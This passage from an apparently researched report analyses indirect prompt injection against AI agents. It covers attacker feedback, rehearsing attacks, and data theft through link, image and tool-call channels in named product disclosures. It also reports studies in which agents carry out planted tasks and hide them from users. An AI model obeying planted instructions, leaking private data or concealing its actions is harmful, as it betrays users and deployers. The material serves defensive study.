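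The same study tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The full system achieved 5 of 9 goals, and a plain injection achieved 1. The researchers ran the Claude Code software with another company's model, MiniMax-M2.1, rather than a Claude model, and set the software to approve permission requests automatically. The result suggests that refinement can help against a commercial agent's software, but a user who reviewed each request might have stopped some of the attacks.

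### One attempt and no feedback

*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, August 2026) studies an attacker in nearly the same position as a stranger writing to a silent agent. The attacker gets one attempt at each target and learns nothing from the target before or after the attempt. It prepares by analysing successful and failed attacks on other examples.

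Across two benchmarks and three models, the one-shot attacker's average success rate ranged from 49% to 83%. In all six combinations of benchmark and model, it did better than IterInject, which had five attempts at each target with feedback, by between 7 and 27 percentage points.

This doesn't mean that feedback is useless, because the one-shot attacker had received a great deal of it in training, before it faced the real target. Hou and colleagues trained it on 1,600 examples from one benchmark and 480 from the other, and the training data included detailed records of what the agents had done.

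The numbers are also imprecise. Each comes from a single run, and one benchmark had only 60 test cases per defence, so a single case changes the rate there by 1.7 points. Hou and colleagues advise treating their narrowest leads over earlier methods as ties. Their attacker knew the user's request and the agent's role, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant would usually have to guess. They tested only defences that work through the agent's prompt.

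| Experiment | What attackers saw of the target | Attempts at the target |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | Five results per submission, but no output | About 550 per participant, over many challenges |
| HackMyClaw (HackMyClaw) | A public log and one batch of replies | About 3 per person |
| AgentVigil (Wang and colleagues) | Success or failure | Ten rounds of testing |
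| IterInject (Chen and colleagues) | The agent's visible actions and their results | Several, up to a fixed limit |
| One-shot injection (Hou and colleagues) | Nothing | One |

### No study isolates feedback

None of these studies varies only the attacker's feedback on the same silent agent. Any two rows of the table also differ in the attacker's method, the number of attempts or the target. Kaneko and Baldwin varied what their attackers could see, but those attackers always received the model's answer.

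*AGENTVIGIL* reports the closest thing to a controlled test. Wang and colleagues replaced their system's method for choosing promising prompts with random choice, so earlier results no longer guided the search. The attack then improved markedly more slowly over the same series of rounds. This is reasonable evidence that success-or-failure feedback is useful. But their attacker tried each prompt on a sample of many different tasks and saw each result, whereas someone attacking a single inbox might see one result per message, or none.

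A direct test of how much silence reduces an attacker's chances would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of attackers the same silent agent, the same defences and the same number of attempts, and show the results to only one group. A third group could see only a side channel, such as whether the agent had opened a link. Abdelnabi and colleagues have released the LLMail-Inject platform, which already records the outcome of each stage separately. Until someone runs such a test, any estimate of the effect is a guess.

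### Rehearsing on a private copy

An agent's lack of replies hides only what happens at the real target. An attacker who can use the same product or model can test messages on their own copy first, where they can read every reply and watch every tool call.

The highest-scoring contestant in LLMail-Inject's first phase beat 36 of the 40 challenges without seeing any of the assistant's output, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, a post from Microsoft's security response centre. The contestant told the organisers that they would have liked to see the output, and noted that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". Wang and colleagues make the same assumption in *AGENTVIGIL*, where the attacker can use the agent as an ordinary customer would.

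How much rehearsal helps depends on whether an attack that works on the copy also works on the target. Wang and colleagues took five of the best prompts their system had developed against one model and tried them on new tasks, against both that model and several others. They counted an attack as successful if any of the five prompts worked. The first four rows of the table cover personal-assistant tasks, and the rest cover web browsing.

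| Model used for rehearsal | Model attacked | Rehearsed attacks | Handcrafted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 65% | 34% |
| o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 28% |
| o3-mini | GPT-4o | 19% | 25% |
| o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 59% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 2 Flash | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 51% |

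When the model stayed the same, the attacks worked nearly as well on new tasks as on the rehearsal tasks. Results varied when the model changed. Attacks rehearsed on GPT-4o did even better on Gemini, but both sets did worse on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than simple handcrafted attacks. Refining a message against one model can evidently make it too specific to that model, so attackers gain most from rehearsal when they know which model the target uses.

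LLMail-Inject provides further evidence. Its contestants developed their attacks against two older models, and after the contest Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on models that the contestants had never faced. These succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. They also succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, although fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against it on earlier benchmarks. Any unauthorised tool call counted as a success in the replays, so these rates are not comparable with the contest's own rate of less than 1%.

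Some attacks also carried over to other tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the same messages to a simplified coding agent running on GPT-4o, and 37% worked. Reworded versions made an agent upload a file in 28% of cases and delete a calendar entry in 45%.

Newer models resisted better when the attacks had not been refined. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write 500 new attacks based on patterns in the successful ones. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and only 10 against GPT-5.2. The researchers did not revise the failures, so an attacker who rehearsed properly would probably do better.

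What an attacker learns against one defence can also help it against another. Hou and colleagues had their attacker learn against one defence and then attack agents that used a different one. Compared with an attacker that had learned against the defence those agents used, it kept 95% of the success rate on one benchmark and 82% on the other.

A private copy of the agent still differs from the target in ways the attacker can't check. It lacks the owner's instructions, the target's memory and the other emails in the inbox, and it may not have the same filters. If a rehearsed attack fails because of one of these differences, the attacker can't tell which one when the agent never replies, though a side channel might help narrow it down.

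Silence therefore protects an agent more when attacks rehearsed elsewhere seldom work on it. The lowest of Hou and colleagues' six average success rates was 49%. At that rate, an attacker would need about two messages on average, and feedback from the target could reduce that number very little. Abdelnabi and colleagues' new attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time. An attacker with that success rate would need about 50 messages on average, assuming that each attempt had the same independent chance, and would gain much more from a signal that shows which messages came close.

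## Link, image and preview fetches

A web request is one of the easiest signals for an outsider to collect, because anyone can run a web server and read its log. But mail programs, chat services and security scanners often fetch URLs without involving a language model, so a request in the log doesn't always mean that an agent obeyed an attacker.

### What the server's owner learns

When a program requests an address, the server's owner learns that the request was made, when, and from which network. The owner also sees the address itself, which may contain a good deal of information. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the harmless example of a link to a car search service that also tells the service that the user lives in London.

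Email senders were using such requests long before agents existed. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, describes how a sender can put the recipient's email address in the URL of an invisible, single-pixel image. When the recipient's mail program displays the message, it requests the image, and the sender learns who viewed the message, when and from where. The request may also carry cookies, which can link the recipient to their other browsing.

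The sender needs the personal detail in the image address to identify the recipient. *Robust identification of email tracking* (2018) explains that an image request alone does not contain enough information to do this. If everyone on a mailing list gets the same image address, the sender can count the requests but can't reliably match them to people.

### Which program made the request

With an agent, most of the uncertainty is about which program made the request and why.

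| What happened | Where the request comes from | Does it show that the model followed an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Mail software loaded an image in the incoming email | The recipient's device or the mail provider | No |
| The agent opened an address with a web tool | The agent's machine or its provider's servers | Often, unless opening links is part of its normal task |
| The interface loaded an image in the agent's answer | The user's device or the product's servers | Usually, though the model may only have copied the address |
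| A chat service made a link preview | The chat service's servers | Usually, unless a person posted the address |
| A person clicked a link | The person's device | Only if the link was in the agent's answer and not just in the original email |

An assistant that checks the links in every invoice it receives will visit a stranger's page without following any hidden instruction, so the visit shows only that it processed the message. A request whose address contains something from the user's private files is much stronger evidence that the assistant followed an instruction, because the sender could not have written that address in advance.

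When a link has to be clicked, the attacker's feedback also depends on the user. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, in which a phishing email made Copilot put private data into a link and prompt the user to click it. Researchers discovered it in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July. If nobody clicks, the attacker can't tell whether the email failed to manipulate Copilot or the user ignored the link. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

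Link previews work without a click because the chat service requests the link itself. The security firm PromptArmor warns that many people now talk to their agents through messaging apps with this feature, and that OpenClaw is exposed by default when used through Telegram. Developers can prevent some of these requests. Willison (2024) passes on a tip from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that an app posting to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages, in which case the attacker has to wait for someone to click the link.

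### How clean the signal was in Silent Egress

Lan and colleagues measured how often hidden instructions made an agent contact a particular server. They put the instructions in a web page's title, metadata, body or link text, sent the agent to the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the data in a single request or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The 0.89 in the paper's summary matches the rate for redirected pages, while the rate for direct visits was 0.88. Complexity made more difference than whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect. The agent made at least one request in about 99% of the runs that required the data all at once, and in about 77% of those that required it in pieces. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, it never contacted the server.

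In this set-up, a request to that server was almost perfect evidence that the agent had followed the instructions. A defender watching the network would have caught attacks that left no sign in the agent's answer. An attacker reading the server's log would also have seen that the agent had followed the instructions, and would have known which message to keep.

The attacker can spot this signal more easily than a defender can, however, because the attacker knows which server to watch, while a defender has to pick out one bad request from everything the agent does online. The zero in the harmless runs counts only requests to the attacker's server, which a harmless page gives an agent no reason to contact. It is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms a monitor would raise over an agent that browses widely.

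The control group was also small. It had zero events in 120 runs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5% (at 95% confidence). If a monitor had that false-alarm rate and one page in 1,000 were malicious, it would raise about 28 false alarms for every real one.

Lan and colleagues also tested defences against a version of the attack that always worked on an undefended agent, with 30 runs for each defence. Stronger instructions in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate to 67%. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference on its own, but combining it with the stronger instructions reduced the rate to 57%. A list of permitted sites reduced it to zero, although the agent still tried to contact the attacker's server in every run.

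That last result is about the best a defender can hope for once the model has been fooled, because the attacker's log stays empty and the owner's log records 30 blocked attempts. The test was easy, though, because the researchers chose a server that was obviously outside the list.

Some of the paper's other numbers are harder to trust. With a filter that blocks random-looking strings, such as passwords and keys, the agent's attempts fell from 100% to zero. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids producing such strings when the filter is on, but they describe no way for the model to know about the filter, which acts on a request the model has already written. They also report that, when the agent sent the data in pieces, sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of runs but within the first three requests in only 16%. By their own definition, the second figure can't be lower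 than the first.

### Why the 88% does not carry over to other models

Lan and colleagues made the attack easy by using a minimal system prompt and explicit directions for the web tool. They still call their rates a lower bound because they used simple, undisguised instructions. They also argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably.

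They tested only qwen2.5:7b, so this argument is speculation, and other evidence doesn't support it as a general rule. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes a study by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg that made 1,068 attempts against each model tested. Some models consistently followed the hidden instructions, while models from some providers resisted nearly all of them. Size didn't reliably predict how vulnerable a model was, which suggests that training matters more.

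A current frontier model might therefore have a success rate far below 88%, as the clean record in HackMyClaw also suggests. Finding out requires testing that model inside the product that uses it. The experiment is better evidence about the signal than about the success rate, because the attacker learns of each successful attack that ends in a request, however many succeed.

### Disclosed cases in products

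Security researchers have found the same channel in commercial assistants. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe an attacker who could email an employee but couldn't query Copilot or see its answers, the same position as a stranger writing to an agent that never replies.

The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the message. Copilot then followed the hidden instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer requested the image automatically, and the employee saw, at most, what looked like a broken image. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click anything.

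The channel predates EchoLeak, although Ravia's (2025) *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* presents that case as the first of its kind. In the Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger recalls reporting a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat that May.

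Where a request originates also affects who can detect it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might not have recorded it, although the attacker's server would still have logged it. An organisation that monitors only its own network could therefore miss such an attack.

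In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo, the AI assistant in Atlassian's workplace products, to organise some tasks. Rovo used its tool for opening web pages to send tasks and documents to the attacker's site. Switching off web search for the whole organisation didn't prevent this, because the setting didn't disable that tool. When the user reopened the chat later, it showed the task suggestions but no trace of the request to the attacker's site.

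Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, describes the other flaw, which Varonis Threat Labs found. After the victim clicked a link, which the attack required, Rovo's web research agent could send company data out. The activity resembled ordinary research in the audit log, and defenders have trouble detecting this when an agent has good reasons to browse.

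The most recent cases are three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which Simonovich (2026) announced in *ReLeak*. Data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises a news report. As with EchoLeak, the email stayed in the inbox until the user asked Copilot for something. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the environment that runs code, but the block failed.

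| Case | What made the request | Dates and fixes | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The interface that displayed the answer | Aim reported it in January 2025; Microsoft fixed it in May; public on 11 June | None |
| ShadowLeak | OpenAI's research agent | Reported in June 2025; fixed in early August | No public evidence of victims |
| Rovo, PromptArmor's finding | Rovo's tool for opening pages | Reported on 23 May 2026; still unfixed more than two months later, when PromptArmor published | None described |
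| RovoBlast | Rovo's web research agent | Varonis published on 7 August 2026; Atlassian had fixed it by 10 August | None described |
| ReLeak | An image address, a file link or code | Microsoft fixed the routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026; public on 3 December | None |

EchoLeak and ReLeak both exploited image loading in Copilot, more than a year apart. Fixing one path evidently left the general problem that a model can write an address and other software will request it. The Rovo and ReLeak findings also give owners a reason to test controls on outgoing traffic rather than assume a setting does what its name suggests.

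All five cases demonstrate data theft, but none of the accounts describes an attacker using the requests to improve later messages. The requests' usefulness as feedback is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, because a request that delivers a stolen document also confirms that the message worked. Rehberger comes close to making this point directly, writing that the agent's connection is itself "a leakage channel that can be abused".

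A missing request is even more ambiguous here than with an agent that reads every message, because the employee may not have asked Copilot a relevant question yet.

### Blocking, prefetching and proxying images

A mailbox owner can choose not to load remote images. Apple's *Change Privacy settings in Mail on Mac* describes an option that blocks all remote content in a message until the user chooses to load it. Until then, the sender sees no request and can't tell whether the message has been read. But the setting covers only Apple's mail program, so an agent that reads the same mailbox through other software and has its own web tool can still make requests.

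Fetching everything on arrival also hides whether anyone read the message, because it sends requests for unread messages too. Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* explains that the Protect Mail Activity feature downloads remote content in the background, whether or not the user engages with the email. Bird's *Apple Mail Privacy Protection's impact on email*, a guide for marketers, warns that senders' reports count these messages as opened even when the recipient hasn't viewed them. The sender still learns that the message reached a working mailbox.

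Prefetching works as a defense only if it happens independently of reading, and it may not always do so. In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, Cardwell tested the feature several times on two iPhones and found that the phones didn't load images until the user opened the message. In some cases, displaying the inbox caused a lookup of the sender's domain name, which revealed that the message had arrived. When Cardwell reported this in early 2025, Apple replied that the feature worked as expected. This is one person's experience with one email account, and Cardwell suggests that the account type or the country might explain it. Still, it shows why an owner who relies on prefetching should check when the requests happen.

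Prefetching can hide whether an agent has read a message, but not what the agent does afterward, because software can't prefetch an address that doesn't exist when the message arrives. In EchoLeak, the model wrote the address later and put private data in it. Fetching that address automatically would complete the theft, however early the software did it.

A proxy requests content on the user's behalf and hides the user's network address. Apple uses two relays run by different organisations. The first has access to the user's address and the second to the email's content, but neither has access to both. In Cardwell's tests, this part of Apple's system worked.

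The proxy still has to send the full web address to the server, so the server's owner sees any data in that address and the time of the request. Reddy and Gujral note that in EchoLeak the attacker's log could show a visit from Microsoft's servers instead of the victim's computer. That would have hidden the victim's location, but the attacker would still have received the victim's documents. A proxy that keeps a copy of what it fetches reveals slightly less, because later requests for the same content don't have to reach the sender.

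### Lists of permitted addresses

A list of permitted sites blocks requests to unlisted servers, as it did in the Silent Egress tests. OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on such a list in ChatGPT. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a permitted site may not end there. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people may learn to click through them.

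OpenAI instead checks whether an independent crawler has already seen the exact address, so it can reject a new address on a famous site and accept an old one on an obscure site. If an address fails the check, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user before opening it. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the warning shows the user the information that would be sent. The same check applies to pages that an agent opens in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and to searches in Deep Research. If a site's owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue its pages, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before opening any link to them.

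These confirmations give part of the decision back to the user. If the user approves, the site receives the request and whatever the request's address contains; otherwise it receives nothing, and its owner can't tell whether the agent tried to contact it.

Rehberger considers the check a significant improvement but thinks small amounts of information can still get out, because the agent still visits addresses that pass, and an outsider may learn something from which public pages it visits. Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes or stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either measure would limit what repeated visits could reveal, but the first visit would remain visible.

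The check also has to run in every app and feature. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, and Rehberger found it missing from its macOS and iOS apps. He worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the current version and may leave it out of new features.

### Browsing from a cache

Only an agent that makes no live requests avoids these visits altogether. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". OpenAI launched the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

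When an agent reads a stored copy of a page, the site owner receives no request. The owner may have seen the earlier visit that created the copy, but cannot tell from it whether or when a particular user's agent read the page. This protects the user more than a proxy does, because a proxy hides the user's network but still lets the visit reach the site.

The setting makes an agent much less useful. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says search results may be stale or missing and ChatGPT may not show images in its regular responses. Deep Research and agent mode stop working, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis. OpenAI recommends the setting for people who handle sensitive data and says most users don't need it.

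Lockdown Mode doesn't stop hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file from reaching the model, and they can still make an answer wrong. The setting also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but can't guarantee that none will occur.

Connected apps are another gap, because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically switch all of them off in workplaces that manage their own accounts. OpenAI advises administrators not to let even a trusted app make changes unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the result.

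## Tool calls whose effects outsiders can see

Many agents take actions such as sending messages, answering invitations or editing shared files, and other people can often see the results. An agent without web access can therefore still show an outsider that it has followed their instructions.

### Who sees an effect, and what it tells them

SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes an attack that the security firm Miggo found in Google Calendar. The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about their schedule, Gemini created a new event, wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings in it and gave the victim a harmless answer. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* quotes Miggo as saying that the attacker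 could see the new event in "many enterprise calendar configurations". Where the attacker couldn't see it, they would have learned nothing from the tool call. Google has since fixed the flaw.

Anyone can read what an agent posts in a public code repository. In July 2026, Noma Labs disclosed GitLost, an attack on the AI agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers posted a request in a public repository, and the agent answered with a public comment containing text from a private one. The attack needed a misconfigured workflow, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). Invariant Labs similarly got Claude 4 Opus to leak private data in a public pull request.

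Some effects are visible only to a limited group. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider persuaded an agent to adopt rules from a document that the outsider could edit. The agent then sent unauthorised emails and removed people from a Discord server. Only the recipients would have seen the emails, but anyone on the server could have noticed that members were missing.

As with web requests, an attacker learns little from a routine action. If an assistant accepts most invitations, an acceptance shows only that it is active, but a comment that quotes a private file proves that the attack worked.

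Outsiders can sometimes see partial success too. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, about 30% of the emails the assistant addressed to the contestant's chosen recipient had the wrong content. An attacker who checks the receiving inbox, as Wang and colleagues assume in *AGENTVIGIL*, could see which part of the request the agent got wrong.

| Effect | Who can see it | What it usually shows |
|---|---|---|
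| Email, chat message or payment | The recipient | Success, or partial success if the content or amount is wrong |
| Submitted form | The form's owner | Success or partial success, depending on the text entered |
| New calendar event | Invited people, and others if the sharing settings allow it | Success if it contains the requested text |
| Reply to an invitation | The organiser | Only activity, if the agent routinely replies |
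| Edit to a shared document | Everyone with access | Success or partial success, or only activity if the agent often edits it |
| Public comment or code change | Anyone | Success or partial success |

### The Superhuman case

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a flaw that let an attacker collect a user's private emails through a Google Form. In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a user asked for a summary of recent mail, and one unopened message contained hidden instructions. The assistant's answer then included an image whose address was a submission to the attacker's form, filled in with text from other emails. The user's browser sent the submission automatically when it tried to load the image, as in EchoLeak. One answer could leak the full text of several emails, or parts of more than 40.

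Superhuman restricted the sites that its interface could contact, but the permitted sites included Google's document service, where anyone can create a form. The attacker could read the form's responses without needing a web server.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday, with more patches by 18 December. PromptArmor reported further problems on 5 January 2026, and Superhuman released patches for them six days later.

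### Successful attacks that the user doesn't notice

The attack success rate counts how often an agent carries out the attacker's goal, whether or not the user finds out. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, split it in two. Let $s_i = 1$ if attempt $i$ succeeded, and $a_i = 1$ if the agent's final answer revealed the attacker's task or its effects. For $n$ attempts, the Covert Success Rate (CSR) and Overt Success Rate (OSR) are

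$$\text{CSR} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1,\ a_i = 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{OSR} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1,\ a_i = 1\}|}{n}$$

The two add up to the attack success rate.

The researchers compared four existing attacks with a new one, ICoA, designed to make the agent resume the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. They tested the attacks on 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, covering banking, the chat service Slack, travel and office work. GPT-4o judged whether each final answer revealed the attack.

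The table gives the results for ICoA. The last column covers tests with Task Shield, a defence that blocks tool calls that don't appear to serve the user's task.

| Model | Attack success rate | Covert | Overt | Covert share of successes | Covert share with Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 19.4% | 65% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 73% | 80% |
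| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 20.6% | 47% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 9.4% | 80% | 89% |

ICoA's covert rate was 3.8 to 12.0 percentage points higher than the strongest existing attack's. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, an earlier version of the work presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tested three models and reported a maximum covert rate of 33.7%, on Qwen3-235B.

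Task Shield reduced the attack success rate to between 4% and 20%, but a larger share of the attacks that still worked were invisible to the user. This is possibly because a call must look relevant to the user's task to get past Task Shield, and the agent may be less likely to mention such a call. For Llama and GPT-4o-mini, this share is based on fewer than 50 successful attacks each.

With a warning in the prompt, the attack succeeded about as often as before on Qwen3-235B, but the covert rate fell from 36% to 21%, so more users would have had a chance to notice. On the other models, the warning changed the covert share of successes by only a few points.

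Lee and colleagues think agents hide these actions largely by accident, because a final answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last. They examined 2,087 cases in which the older attacks succeeded. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent answered straight after the attacker's task, while in 68% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task first. About three in ten cases in each group don't fit this pattern, so task order is only part of the explanation.

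The judge seems reliable. In a sample of 500 successful attacks, GPT-4o classified 198 as covert, compared with 201 for human annotators and 214 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But "covert" means only that the answer doesn't mention the attack, so it may still be visibly poor. Qwen3-235B completed 90% of users' tasks without an attack and 35% under ICoA. Some users would have noticed that something was wrong, without learning what else the agent had done.

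These models are also old. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that none of the newer models it tested, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, followed AgentDojo's own attack, although another kind of planted instruction did get agents to act. Attacks would probably succeed less often on current models. The split between covert and overt may last longer, because it depends on what an agent reports.

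A public competition tested stronger models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the agents did carry out the harmful action, Opus met the concealment criteria about 24% of the time and Gemini about 53%. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action required, so an outsider without this information would probably succeed less often.

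### Different views of the same action

Both studies measured only what the user could see. What an outsider could see depends on the action.

In one of Lee and colleagues' banking examples, a user asked Qwen3-235B for their total spending in March 2022. The agent gave the correct figure, $1,050, but it had also sent a small payment to the attacker's account, with the name of the user's music subscription in the subject line. The attacker would have learned from the payment both the name of the subscription and that the instructions had worked.

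In one of the competition's scenarios, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the user's summary. The user could miss the deadline, but no outsider would see a change, so a real attacker would not know whether to try again.

The payment is more useful to an attacker who wants to refine a message, because a user who has noticed nothing will probably keep using the agent. A success the user notices gives the attacker the same signal once, but the user may then switch off the agent or report the message.

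### Private data inside a permitted tool call

An agent can also make the call the user wanted but include too much information in it. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, using invented user profiles that contained an age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The agent had to draft details of a product offer. In most sessions, a memo from an untrusted source claimed, in increasingly forceful terms, that the four details were required. The researchers used OpenClaw to run each combination of six pressure levels and four privacy policy levels once on each of five models. They counted a session as a disclosure if the tool call's arguments contained at least one of the four details.

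| Model | Sessions with a disclosure, out of 24 | Disclosures under the strictest policy, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 (75.0%) | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 (62.5%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 (45.8%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 (45.8%) | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 (20.8%) | 1 |

When an agent disclosed anything, it usually disclosed most of the profile, an average of 3.25 of its four details. Clearer rules lowered the disclosure rate, which was 67% when the prompt contained no privacy rule and 27% when the prompt explicitly ranked the policy above any memo.

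Haiku's low figure is partly an artefact, because the researchers could extract arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses and in effect counted the other ten as safe. Among the 14, the disclosure rate was 36%. The ranking of the models is also uncertain because the researchers ran each combination only once.

The software captured every call locally and sent nothing, so these are rates of attempted disclosure. In a live system, whoever runs the receiving service would see the arguments. An attacker with access to those arguments would also learn from the number of details filled in how far the memo had worked.

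The agents' wording did not reliably indicate what they disclosed. Dong and colleagues searched the responses for language about making an exception to a prohibition. The two DeepSeek models disclosed data in 26 sessions but never used such language.

Data can also leave without appearing word for word. In a separate test, the policy allowed the two DeepSeek models to map three income levels to three product tiers. They did so correctly in all 30 calls, so the tier identified which of the three incomes the user had (1.585 bits of information). When the policy forbade any use of income, the tier stayed the same in all 60 calls. A check that looks only for copied values would miss a leak of this kind.

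Dong and colleagues propose software that compares each tool-call argument with a record of where the data came from and where it may go. In a replay of recorded calls, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three authorised ones. This test confirms that the software runs as designed, but is too small to show how well it would work in practice.

### Asking the user first

Many products ask for approval before an agent does something with outside consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer decided whether to approve six legitimate and six malicious requests.

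| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

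Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The fourth screen's advantage over the third was 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

Even the best screen let through nearly a quarter of the attacks, and it took twice as long as the basic prompt. Someone who reviews 50 actions a day would spend about 28 minutes instead of 14. They would also have to deal with the legitimate actions they refused by mistake. In the study, that was about one in seven legitimate actions.

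Real users may do worse, because they get used to approving requests and rarely see an attack. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

Users might pay more attention to approval prompts if they saw fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approves actions inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running code. This approach suits the problem of visible effects quite well, because an action normally has to leave the sandbox before an outsider can see it.

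The approval must also come from a person. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) tested a tool that deleted a note only if the call included a confirmation setting. The models often supplied the setting themselves, and 127 of 169 attempted malicious deletions succeeded even though the planted text never mentioned the setting. In two coding tools that showed the user a dialog first, cancelling the dialog stopped the call.

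### Restricting recipients and checking content

A list of permitted recipients stops an agent from emailing unlisted addresses, regardless of the model's output. This removes the attacker's easiest way to observe an email. The list offers less protection against an attacker who is already on it, such as a supplier whose invoices the agent handles.

The list also ignores content. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into the report, and the agent then submits a request to send the report to the auditor. The list would allow this because the auditor is a permitted recipient, even though the user didn't permit sending the raw rows. Superhuman's list had a similar weakness, because it approved a site without distinguishing between its users.

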